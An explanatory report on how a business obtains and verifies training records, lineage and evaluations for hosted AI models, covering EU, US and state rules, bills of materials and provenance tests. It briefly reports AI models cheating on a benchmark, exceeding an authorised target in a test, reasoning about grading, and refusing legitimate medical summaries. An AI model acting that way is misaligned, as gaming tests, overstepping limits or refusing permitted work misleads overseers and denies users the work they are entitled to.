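If the insurer had bought a finished underwriting assistant from a software vendor, it would be only a deployer. Article 53 would then entitle the vendor, not the insurer, to the model documents, because the model's producer owes them to companies that intend to build the model into a system.

Article 13 of the Act instead requires the provider of a high-risk system to give deployers instructions for use that cover the system's accuracy, its known limits, the human oversight it needs and how to collect its logs. The instructions must include information about training data only where appropriate. Article 26 requires deployers to follow those instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system and keep any logs they control for at least six months. An insurer that kept its logs for only six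 months would no longer have them if an applicant complained after a year.

A reasonable argument for this is that the vendor chose the model, wrote the prompts and can test the whole product, so its figures for the assistant should be more useful to the insurer than the producer's figures for the model alone. But a deployer then depends on the vendor to notice a problem in the model documents and pass it on. And if the system isn't high-risk, Article 13 doesn't apply, so the deployer may get nothing beyond the contract and the public training summary.

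Under Article 25, a deployer can become a provider without meaning to if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a company would become a provider if it bought a general office chatbot and started using it to assess insurance applicants. The original supplier then has to give the company information and help, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Many companies would need to check their supplier's terms of use to know whether the supplier has to help them.

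Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its components and services. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The exception for open-source components doesn't cover general-purpose models, which implies that such models count as components. A hosting service might count too, which would matter because Article 53 places duties on producers but none on a cloud company that merely runs someone else's model. Neither article requires that customers be able to verify which model answered.

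### When fine-tuning makes a customer a producer

Fine-tuning is further training of a model, usually on a much smaller set of specialised data. A company that modifies a general-purpose model, for example by fine-tuning it, can become the provider of the modified model. According to a recital of the Code in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, the company's documentation duties should then be limited to the modification, so it wouldn't have to reconstruct the original training run.

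Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, whoever modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Customers usually can't find out the training figure, which the form reserves for authorities. When that figure is unknown and the original model has systemic risk, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

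Suppose the insurer fine-tunes such a model on 200,000 medical files of 5,000 tokens each, where a token is a short piece of text. That makes a billion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so for a model with 100 billion parameters the total is

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²⁰ operations.

This is about 5,500 times below the threshold. Hardly any ordinary customer will become a producer under the Act by fine-tuning. The insurer should still record what it did, since nobody else will have an independent reason to keep its training files and settings. The threshold also does not apply to Article 25, so a deployer that fine-tuned the model inside a high-risk system it bought might still count as having substantially modified that system.

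### The insurer's duties from 2 December 2027

This year the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to two different dates. The rules apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

The earlier date applies to the insurer. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring as an example of a high-risk use affecting access to essential services. Annex III, the Act's full list of such high-risk uses, also includes risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. The later date would apply to something like the AI inside a medical device, but underwriting software has no medical purpose.

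The Act exempts some systems on the list that only perform preparatory tasks, but never systems that profile people. Estimating someone's health risk from a medical history is almost certainly profiling, so the insurer probably can't rely on the exemption, even if its model only drafts an assessment and an underwriter decides.

From that date, the insurer will have duties as the provider and the deployer of its application. As provider, it must write technical documentation that covers the application's accuracy and use of third-party models, and keep it for 10 years. The application must produce logs, which the insurer must keep for at least six months, or longer where other law requires it. As deployer, the insurer must assess the application's effect on fundamental rights before using it. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission has published a draft template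 for this assessment and is taking comments until 15 January 2027.

For systems already in use before the starting date, the high-risk rules generally apply only after a significant change in design. The insurer could try to avoid the rules by launching early and changing little, but hosts retire models, often within a couple of years, and the insurer would then need to switch to a new one. It is unclear whether that switch counts as a significant change in design, and an insurer that assumes it doesn't is taking a risk with its most sensitive system.

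Under these rules, a national authority that examines the insurer's application can ask the AI Office to obtain the producer's documentation, and the Code lists such examinations as a main reason for these requests. Oddly, the authority could then read about the model's training stages, data selection and bias checks, while the insurer that has to defend the application could not. The authority has to keep the documents confidential, so the insurer can't get them that way, but it can fill part of the gap with its own tests.

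### Enforcement since August 2026

The documentation duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to models for evaluation, and order corrective measures. It can also fine producers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission adopted the procedure for its own model evaluations two weeks before its enforcement powers began, and the procedure covers access through APIs, according to Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026).

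The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that producers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents producers, found the requests less simple than their title, "Simple request for information". According to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a Spanish blog post, they went to more than 30 producers. Some were about safety, and others were about copyright and transparency and went especially to companies that hadn't published a training summary. The blogger's clients, who build on other companies' APIs, tended to see this as OpenAI's problem, not theirs.

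In November the Commission contacted OpenAI and Anthropic again. According to Uuk's newsletter, the Commission asked how many safety incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

These requests can establish whether a producer has the required documents, but customers don't see the answers, which may be only the producer's unverified claims. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell object that the most demanding duties rest on producers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and evaluation results. The groups campaign for stricter enforcement, but they are right that requesting a document can't show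 that it is false unless someone compares it with other evidence.

The AI Office has opened a dedicated channel for customers that are downstream providers to report suspected infringements by the producers of the models they use, and it promises to treat reports confidentially, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). 高 explains that complaints can concern missing technical documentation, copyright policy or cybersecurity. If the insurer's producer ignored a request for 14 days, the insurer could report it through this channel. The insurer should keep the request, the date and any reply.

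A company that only deploys a system can't use that channel. There is a general complaint tool, but it covers only the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, mainly those whose provider also made the underlying model. National authorities supervise most others, and some countries have been slow to prepare. A European Parliament briefing found that only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single point of contact by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

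### The White House accord

The United States has no federal law like Article 53. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force in December. They have now agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for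 finishing their work.

Hiring an auditor is a step towards the independent checks that Brundage and colleagues want, and most of the leading American producers have committed to it. But a company could meet the December deadline just by signing an engagement letter. None of the five dated commitments includes giving customers the auditor's findings, or even a summary.

Two important hosts are also missing. Amazon and Microsoft run or sell access to other companies' models and are not among the signatories.

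### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been binding since 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. When one of these larger companies releases a new model, it must publish a report that gives the model's intended uses and restrictions, summarizes its assessment of catastrophic risks, and states how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also publish the safety framework it follows. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

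The rule on redaction is the most useful part for evidence. A company may remove trade secrets from what it publishes, but it must describe and justify the removal as far as it can and keep the unredacted information for five years, half as long as the EU Code's 10 years. A customer then at least knows that something is missing, and a court could later ask for it.

Since the reports are public, a European insurer can save them as easily as a Californian one, but they will contain little about underwriting. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one where a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. A model that misreads one blood test in 30 could harm many applicants without coming close to that threshold.

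New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with agreed amendments that brought it close to the Californian law. It requires large producers to publish their safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. Under the agreed terms it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so customers can't rely on it yet. Neither law gives customers a right to ask a producer for anything, which is the main difference from Article 53.

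### What American bank supervisors expect

Banks have had guidance on models for much longer than AI companies have. For 15 years the main text was SR 11-7, a 2011 letter on managing the risk that a bank acts on a wrong or misused model, and many companies outside banking borrowed from it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, and the two other federal bank regulators issued the same text.

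The new guidance explicitly covers models that a bank buys. It acknowledges that vendors may not share their code, data or methods, but says the same principles apply. Sound practice includes validating the vendor's product, understanding its design, development data and performance, and continuing to compare its outputs with actual outcomes. A bank that followed this for a hosted language model would need quite a lot of information from the producer.

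However, a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so the guidance covers a vendor's statistical credit score but not a language model that writes credit assessments. The footnote leaves the controls for excluded tools to each bank's own risk management. Even for the models it covers, the guidance isn't enforceable, although supervisors can act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

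The regulators knew that this left a gap. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced a coming request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI, in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the notice that accompanied the guidance. In November the agency issued a framework for its examiners that applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. The framework's title refers to "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI of any kind.

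The OCC's framework (2026) has 16 components, including vendor risk, testing, documentation and internal audit. In it, the OCC advises examiners to look at the consequences of failure, not at how sophisticated the technology is. By that standard, a simple program that can start payments may deserve more control than an advanced model that only drafts internal text. The insurer's model also only drafts text, but its drafts affect whether people get health cover, so an examiner applying the same test would probably want strong evidence.

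The framework doesn't bind banks, however, and it doesn't establish supervisory expectations for them, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). It matters in practice because it lets banks read in advance the questions that examiners are likely to ask.

State examiners have similar material. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and that in September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining AI. So an American bank may well have to show an examiner documents about a hosted model, but it lacks the right to obtain them from the producer that Article 53 gives a European downstream provider. The bank has to negotiate that right into its contract before signing.

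## Obtaining and checking a record of how the model was trained

An enterprise that negotiates for training records, as American banks have to, needs to know what a complete one contains. It covers five kinds of information:

- **Base model:** the exact version from which training started, unless the producer started from random weights.
- **Data:** the source, version and licence of each dataset, and how the producer filtered it.
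- **Fine-tuning:** each later stage of training, with its own data and settings.
- **Other models' outputs:** which models wrote any of the training text. Training one model on another's answers is known as distillation.
- **Merges:** which models the producer combined by mixing their weights, and in what proportions.

The record also has to connect these steps. The simplest way is to hash the model file at the end of each step and again at the start of the next. If H is the hash function, then for every step i

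H(model that step i produced) = H(model that step i + 1 started from).

An auditor with the files can follow matching hashes from the released model back to the first training run. A mismatch means a step is missing or somebody changed a file between steps. Matching hashes don't prove that the list of data is complete.

Some software writes the training record automatically, which makes omissions harder. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) describes several such tools. AIBoMGen generates and signs the record during training. AICert uses hardware to bind the training settings and dataset hashes to the resulting model.

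### What a producer can't reconstruct later

The producer has to write this record during training, because much of the information soon disappears. Websites change, so a second crawl of the same addresses collects different text. Producers delete intermediate models to save storage. If a model wrote some of the training data and has since been shut down, nobody can generate that data again.

A producer that rebuilds the record two years later can still list its data contracts and probably name the base model, but it can't hash a file it no longer has. Its signature on the rebuilt record would show what the company was willing to state in 2028 about a training run in 2026. A hash it gave to customers in 2026 would be much better evidence.

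Recent government guidance includes a "generation context" field, which shows whether the author compiled the record before, during or after the build. For a model, the build would be training. The insurer should ask for this information.

### The fields of an AI bill of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* in July 2026 with partners from other countries. It names two widely used SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX.

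In CycloneDX, the field `pedigree.ancestors` lists the models from which a model derives, and `datasets` points to a separate entry for each dataset. CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* gives the example of a text-to-speech model whose ancestor is version 0.9.0 of another model. The entry links to the ancestor's own record, so a reader can trace the chain further back. Ecma (2025), a standards body, adopted CycloneDX 1.7, the current version, as a standard in December 2025.

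SPDX has had separate profiles for AI models and datasets since April 2024, according to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025). The *informationAboutTraining* page defines SPDX's training field as a single free-text entry that can cover data, algorithms and fine-tuning. Free text is easy to fill in but hard for software to check. Bennet's *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (2026) explains that a test release of the next version increases the number of relationship types between components from 59 to 76.

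The main guidance on what to put in these formats is a voluntary list of minimum elements, published in May by the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). It covers most of a lineage record, including the models a producer used for fine-tuning or distillation, each dataset's origin and licence, and the methods for creating synthetic data. However, it includes lineage only as part of a general "model description" and doesn't mention merges. A producer could record a merge in CycloneDX by entering two ancestors and giving the proportions in the notes.

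The table shows a short invented entry for the insurer's model, here called Halden 3. The last column is an estimate of what a closed producer would usually share, based on the EU form and the training summaries that the law requires.

| Field | Producer's own entry | Insurer's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | Halden 3, 10 March 2026 | Same |
| Ancestors | Two unreleased models, Halden 3 Base (70%) and Halden 3 Clinical (30%), merged | **Withheld** |
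| Models used for distillation | Halden 2 Large, which wrote 40 million sample answers | **Withheld** |
| Datasets | Common Crawl, July 2025; 2 million articles from three medical publishers | "Web data and licensed data" |
| Dataset hashes | One for each dataset | **Withheld** |
| Dataset licences | Three publishing contracts; no licence for most web pages | **Withheld** |
| Training | Four stages, with data and settings for each | General description |
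| Model hash | A SHA-256 value | **Withheld** |
| Known limitations | Misreads some scanned laboratory tables | Same, perhaps in less detail |

Under CISA's guidance, if a required field is empty, the record's author should state whether the information is unknown or withheld, and recipients may treat the record as incomplete if essential data is withheld. The difference matters a lot to the insurer, because a producer that withholds its dataset licences may have good ones, while a producer that enters "unknown" doesn't know the terms on which it trained its own model. Since the guidance isn't binding, the insurer should put these rules in its contract.

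The insurer can follow the same rule in a bill of materials for its own underwriting application. Under both sets of guidance, an author who can't access a file should enter its hash as unknown, so the insurer would enter Halden 3's hash that way.

CISA also warns that online services change so often that a new record for every change could overwhelm both sides. This concern is fair for the software around a model, but it is less convincing for a pinned version, a dated model that the host promises not to change, because one record should last until the host retires it.

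### How incomplete public records are

Nobody has measured the private records kept by producers of closed models. The available studies cover open models, mostly on Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models and datasets.

Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, traced 124,278 chains, each from a dataset to a model trained on it to an application that uses the model. Their best-known figure, that 95.8% of models lack required documents, concerns licence text, not lineage. They searched the repositories of 4,077 models labelled with one of three permissive licences (MIT, Apache-2.0 and BSD-3-Clause) for the full text of the licence. Only 171 had it, and only 132 (3.2% of the 4,077) also had a copyright notice.

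These licences let anyone reuse a model as long as the licence text and notices go with it. Jewitt and colleagues, who note that they aren't lawyers, argue that a label without the text leaves it unclear whether reuse is permitted. Their search found 93.6% of the relevant material in a validation test, so it could have missed some files, but that error is far too small to explain the result.

The lineage figures come from an earlier step. Of the 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face in August 2025, 7.1% declared their training datasets and 29.6% declared a base model. The audit could follow only chains with a declared dataset, so it left out most of the models with the worst lineage records.

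More popular models have better records. Erfan and colleagues generated bills of materials for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each, and 39% listed a dataset. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and the highest was 68.7. Almost every record had a description, but only 211 descriptions were more than placeholder text. The scores partly reflect the software that generated the records. Several fields, including intended use, were empty for all 97,940 models, though some publishers had almost certainly stated what their models were for.

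Even a completed licence field may not be informative. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) sorted licences into seven categories and discarded 32,161 of 264,431 chains, about 12%, because each had at least one licence label that fitted none of the categories.

A closed producer could keep much better records than these. But if it trained on public datasets or started from a public model, it can pass on only what their publishers recorded about them and what it found out itself.

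### Testing ancestry through an API

A customer without a reliable record can look for signs in the model's behaviour that it was derived from another model. A language model assigns a probability to each token it might write next, and a model and those derived from it tend to assign similar probabilities to the same text. Some APIs return the logarithms of these probabilities along with the text.

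Kim and Lee, in *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, tested whether an outside auditor who does not control the prompts could use log-probabilities to detect a descendant of a known model. They compared 182 variants in six model families, including similar models from the same family that were not descendants. Their test needed one log-probability per token and did not have to be trained.

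The test achieved an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.85 to 1.00. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen descendant scores higher than a randomly chosen non-descendant. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1. At 0.85, the test would rank about 15 of every 100 such pairs in the wrong order.

The test could not identify which descendant was behind the API or reconstruct the family tree, and a host could use hidden instructions designed to defeat it. It did not work without log-probabilities, although methods that compare the text of answers could still work if the auditor knew the prompts. Kim and Lee recommend using the results as "triage", to decide which services to examine more closely.

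*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* describes one way to test whether a model was derived from another: compare the text they produce, using unrelated models as a baseline. In tests on more than 600 models, 90–95% of those the method flagged were descendants, and it found 80–90% of all descendants. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the models most enterprises buy.

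The first of these percentages also depends on how common descendants are. Suppose, with invented figures, that a test catches 85% of descendants and wrongly flags 5% of other models. If 50 of 100 services are descendants, the test flags 42.5 of them and 2.5 others on average, so 94% of the flagged services are descendants. If only 10 are descendants, it flags 8.5 of them and 4.5 others, and the share falls to 65%. An insurer that tested every vendor it used would probably be closer to the second case.

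Newer work gets further than Kim and Lee by assuming more. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (November 2026) infers models' family trees from log-probabilities. The tester must be able to submit any text and get the probability of each token in it, and must know which tasks the models could have been fine-tuned on. The insurer doesn't know those tasks for a closed model. Finding that two models are related also doesn't show which came first. *Witness Overlap* (2026) tries to tell parent from child, but only within already identified families of open-weight models.

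*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) returns a set of likely ancestors instead of a single name. It repeatedly tests whether the remaining candidates are equally similar to the suspect, and if they aren't, it moves the most similar one into the set. To detect a difference in similarity of size δ, the number of prompts N has to grow roughly as

N ∝ σ²/δ²

where σ² is the variance of the measurements. Halving the difference therefore takes four times as many prompts, which makes distant ancestors expensive to find.

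All of these methods need a copy of the possible ancestor, or at least its outputs, for comparison. Halden 3 descends from two models that its producer never released, so no outsider could match it to them. API tests work much better for detecting when a supposedly original model derives from a public one.

An auditor with access to the weights could learn more. *modelDNA* (2026) samples parts of a model's weights and compares them with a database to tell apart copies, compressed copies, fine-tuned versions and merges. It reports only that weights are "statistically consistent with derivation from" another model, and shows each score beside those of unrelated models. This caution comes from a dispute over the Pangu model, in which people argued for days about a similarity score of 0.927 before anyone compared it with the scores of unrelated models.

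### Fingerprints that the owner prepares

The owner of a model can use its full access to the weights to prepare a test in advance. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) do this with multiple-choice questions in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*. Suppose the owner's model answers B to a question. The owner picks an answer the model is unlikely to give, say D, and searches for extra text that makes the model switch to D. The owner keeps the altered question secret as a fingerprint.

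To choose good fingerprints, Wu and colleagues calculate the log-odds of the target answer, L = log(q/(1 − q)), where q is its probability. The margin of a fingerprint is

Γ = min(L with the extra text, −L without it).

A margin of 2 means the model gives D a probability of at least 88% with the extra text and at most 12% without it. The owner then sends many such questions to a suspect service and counts how often it gives the target answer. Models descended from the owner's tend to make the same unusual switches between answers, while independently trained models mostly don't.

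The average AUROC over four model families was 0.986. Three families had perfect scores, so the fourth scored about 0.94. The method needs only ordinary text from the suspect's API, so it can be used on services where Kim and Lee's test would fail. Unlike a watermark, a fingerprint doesn't require the owner to alter the model, so it also works for models that are already public.

But the insurer can't make fingerprints for models whose weights it doesn't have, and each set of fingerprints can test for descent from only one source model. The owner also has an interest in finding a match, but it could reduce suspicion by giving an outside party a hash of the questions and the pass mark before testing anyone's model.

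### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, released its Composer 2 model in March 2026. Users spotted references to Kimi, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and pressed Cursor to explain them. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that the company then confirmed it had started from Kimi K2.5. A commentator's account, *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*, quotes the first acknowledgment, from Cursor's Lee Robinson: "Yep, Composer 2 started from an open-source base!"

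The same commentator points out that K2.5's licence requires some products built on it to display its name prominently, and that Cursor's interface showed only "Composer 2". This doesn't prove a breach, since a company can agree separate terms with a model's owner.

Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing power for the final model was used for the base. If so, Cursor used about three times as much computing power as Moonshot. The EU threshold for becoming a model's provider is one third of the original model's computing power, so Cursor would have exceeded it about ninefold. If the Act treats a coding model as general-purpose, Cursor would owe documents to companies that build Composer 2 into their own systems. Under the Code's form, those documents would name K2.5 because Moonshot had already released it.

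Users found this ancestor because its name had leaked, and a more careful company would have removed the name. Moonshot could have used fingerprints to look for its model, and outsiders could have compared Composer 2 with the public weights. But so much further training might have weakened the signal. The successor, Composer 2.5, has 1.04 trillion parameters, about 260 times as many as the largest model in the 600-model study.

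Cursor has since become more open. It described how it trained Composer 2 in a paper, and the base of Composer 2.5 is publicly known to be K2.5 again. Cursor still has not disclosed the data it added, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. A producer has a reasonable case for keeping such data and its unreleased models secret, but a much weaker case for hiding that another company made the base. The insurer should at least ask the producer to state in writing whether another company made the base.

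## Using the producer's capability evaluations and adding the customer's own

Even a complete training record wouldn't show how often Halden 3, the fictional model the insurer uses, misreads a blood test, so someone has to measure it. A producer tests its model before release, but mainly for general ability and for dangers such as help with weapons. The insurer can test for misread blood tests using its application forms and underwriters who know what a good assessment looks like.

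### Who can run which test

Producers publish many of their results in system cards, reports that are released with a model and also describe its safeguards and known problems. Some of the tests need versions of the model that customers never get. To find out what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards, testers use a version that doesn't refuse and switch off the filters around it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the commercial service's guardrails can hide what the model is capable of, and its rate limits may keep testers from collecting enough data for statistically significant results. An insurer that asked Halden 3 about nerve agents would learn only that the service refuses, and might lose its account.

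Producers also have checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, which they can use to find out when a behaviour first appeared. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section that a customer could not have produced, on "metagaming" in training, where a model reasons about how it will be graded.

| Question | Who can test it | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| What could the model do without safeguards? | Producer, or evaluators it admits | A version that doesn't refuse |
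| When did a behaviour appear? | Producer, or evaluators it admits | Training checkpoints |
| Could it help someone make a weapon? | Producer, specialist evaluators, governments | Experts and dangerous test material |
| How accurate is it on the insurer's applications? | Insurer | Past cases with known answers |
| Does it refuse legitimate work? | Insurer | Cases on sensitive subjects |
| Does it use the insurer's software correctly? | Insurer | A test copy of that software |
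| What does an acceptable draft cost? | Insurer | API bills and staff time |
| Does it behave the same when nothing suggests a test? | Nobody, reliably | |
| Will it fail in a way nobody has thought of? | Nobody | |

A model may fail the insurer by refusing to summarise a medical history that mentions an overdose or a suicide attempt. The insurer should count refusals separately, because an accuracy score for completed drafts would leave them out.

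Neither side's tests can show that the host serves the model that the producer evaluated, which takes proof from the host.

### Reading a system card

A score in a system card applies to one model under one set of conditions. The insurer should write down seven things about each result it plans to rely on.

1. The exact version. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers two models, Astra and Sol. OpenAI rates Astra "High" for AI self-improvement and Sol below that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). A customer that uses Sol can't quote Astra's results.
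2. The safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases in one test "without production safeguards", and that GPT-6 Astra never did. The sentence leaves it unclear whether Astra also ran without them, so the comparison may not be like for like. Customers should treat results without safeguards as closer to a worst case than to what they will normally see.
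3. The tools. A model that can run code or search the web may score much higher than the same model without them. The insurer should ignore gains from tools that its application doesn't provide.
4. The effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. A headline score may come from a setting that is too slow or expensive for 200 applications a day.
5. The number of attempts. The software developer Simon Willison cites a GPT-6 Astra score of 99.2% "within four attempts" on a test of analysing compiled programs. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model could reach that score by succeeding only 70% of the time on each attempt, since 1 − 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.992. The insurer's model drafts each assessment once.
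6. Who ran the test. The GPT-6 Astra card puts results from the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a safety lab, in sections of their own.
7. Changes since publication. OpenAI revised that card's section on alignment six days after publishing it. Among other changes, OpenAI added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". An insurer that saved only the first version would have missed the warning, so it should keep dated copies and reread the change log.

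A result can pass all seven checks and still mislead if the model cheated. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of 23 tasks from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating included searching the internet for published solutions. Explicit warnings reduced cheating but didn't stop it. Kouremetis's employer, Dreadnode, sells AI security tools, and earlier audits of the same benchmark found far less cheating. Still, the insurer should prefer results where somebody read the transcripts as well as the scores.

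### The same model at 70% and 100%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it in November 2026, but only with a special set-up. It scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The weights were the same in both cases.

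The difference comes from the harness, the software that controls a model's tools and what it retains between requests. The standard harness gives every producer's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The provider adapter, a second harness, uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit the model's context window.

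ARC Prize, which runs the test, published a full breakdown for the earlier GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Costs here are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Effort setting | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
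| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The effort setting changed the score by up to 45 percentage points on the standard harness and by about three with the adapter. A customer therefore can't assume that a drop from "max" to "low" reduces accuracy by the same amount in every application. A lower setting may not save money either. On the standard harness, the run with no reasoning effort cost almost twice as much as the run at maximum effort. The insurer should measure the cost of a finished draft rather than estimate it from the price list.

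OpenAI's launch announcement said that GPT-6 Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" without naming the harness in that sentence. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised this. OpenAI can reasonably reply that customers who use its API can turn on the same features. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued that the standard harness understated its models. ARC Prize now reports both results. The standard result is better for comparing producers, and the adapted one for predicting what a customer using those features will get.

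A customer should use the result whose set-up is closest to its own. If its cloud platform doesn't preserve reasoning between requests, that is the 70.3% result. Neither figure matters much for the insurer, because Halden 3 processes each medical history in a single request and nothing has to carry over to the next.

### What outside evaluators add

Outside evaluators can check a producer's work or run tests of their own. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, checked Anthropic's work by reviewing part of the company's February 2026 risk report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it read five passages that the public version leaves out and a draft of an internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Customers couldn't have got any of this material on their own. METR also tries to mark the conclusions that rest on evidence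 the public can't see. METR (2026) published its original review as well as the update, so readers can see what changed.

Many evaluators have had much less to work with. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. At the first, an evaluator can only send prompts and read outputs, and has little information about the model. At the second, the evaluator also gets substantial information about the model and limited access to its internals, such as log-probabilities. At the third, the evaluator can also fine-tune the model and examine its internal activity in full. A finding of "no dangerous capability" is much stronger at the third level than at the first, so the insurer should record which level the evaluator had.

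Outside evaluators' access to models has improved a lot this year. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for a pilot assessment in February and March, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access like that of its own employees, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). However, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements "may not amount to much" if evaluators have too few resources or their findings carry little weight in the company's decisions.

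Evaluators also need the right to publish. METR will publish its assessments of Anthropic, but the auditors that six companies promised to hire under the White House accord have no stated duty to publish theirs. Anthropic withholds some of the evidence itself, on the grounds that it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, accepts redactions for reasons like these but calls for a time limit on the process. It also calls for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering finding.

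Funding is the hardest of these problems to fix, because much of the field's money comes from people who work at AI companies. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. These were all unrestricted donations, and the companies themselves paid nothing. Transluce deserves credit for publishing the figures, but a customer should still look for a second evaluator with different donors before relying on a favourable finding about either company.

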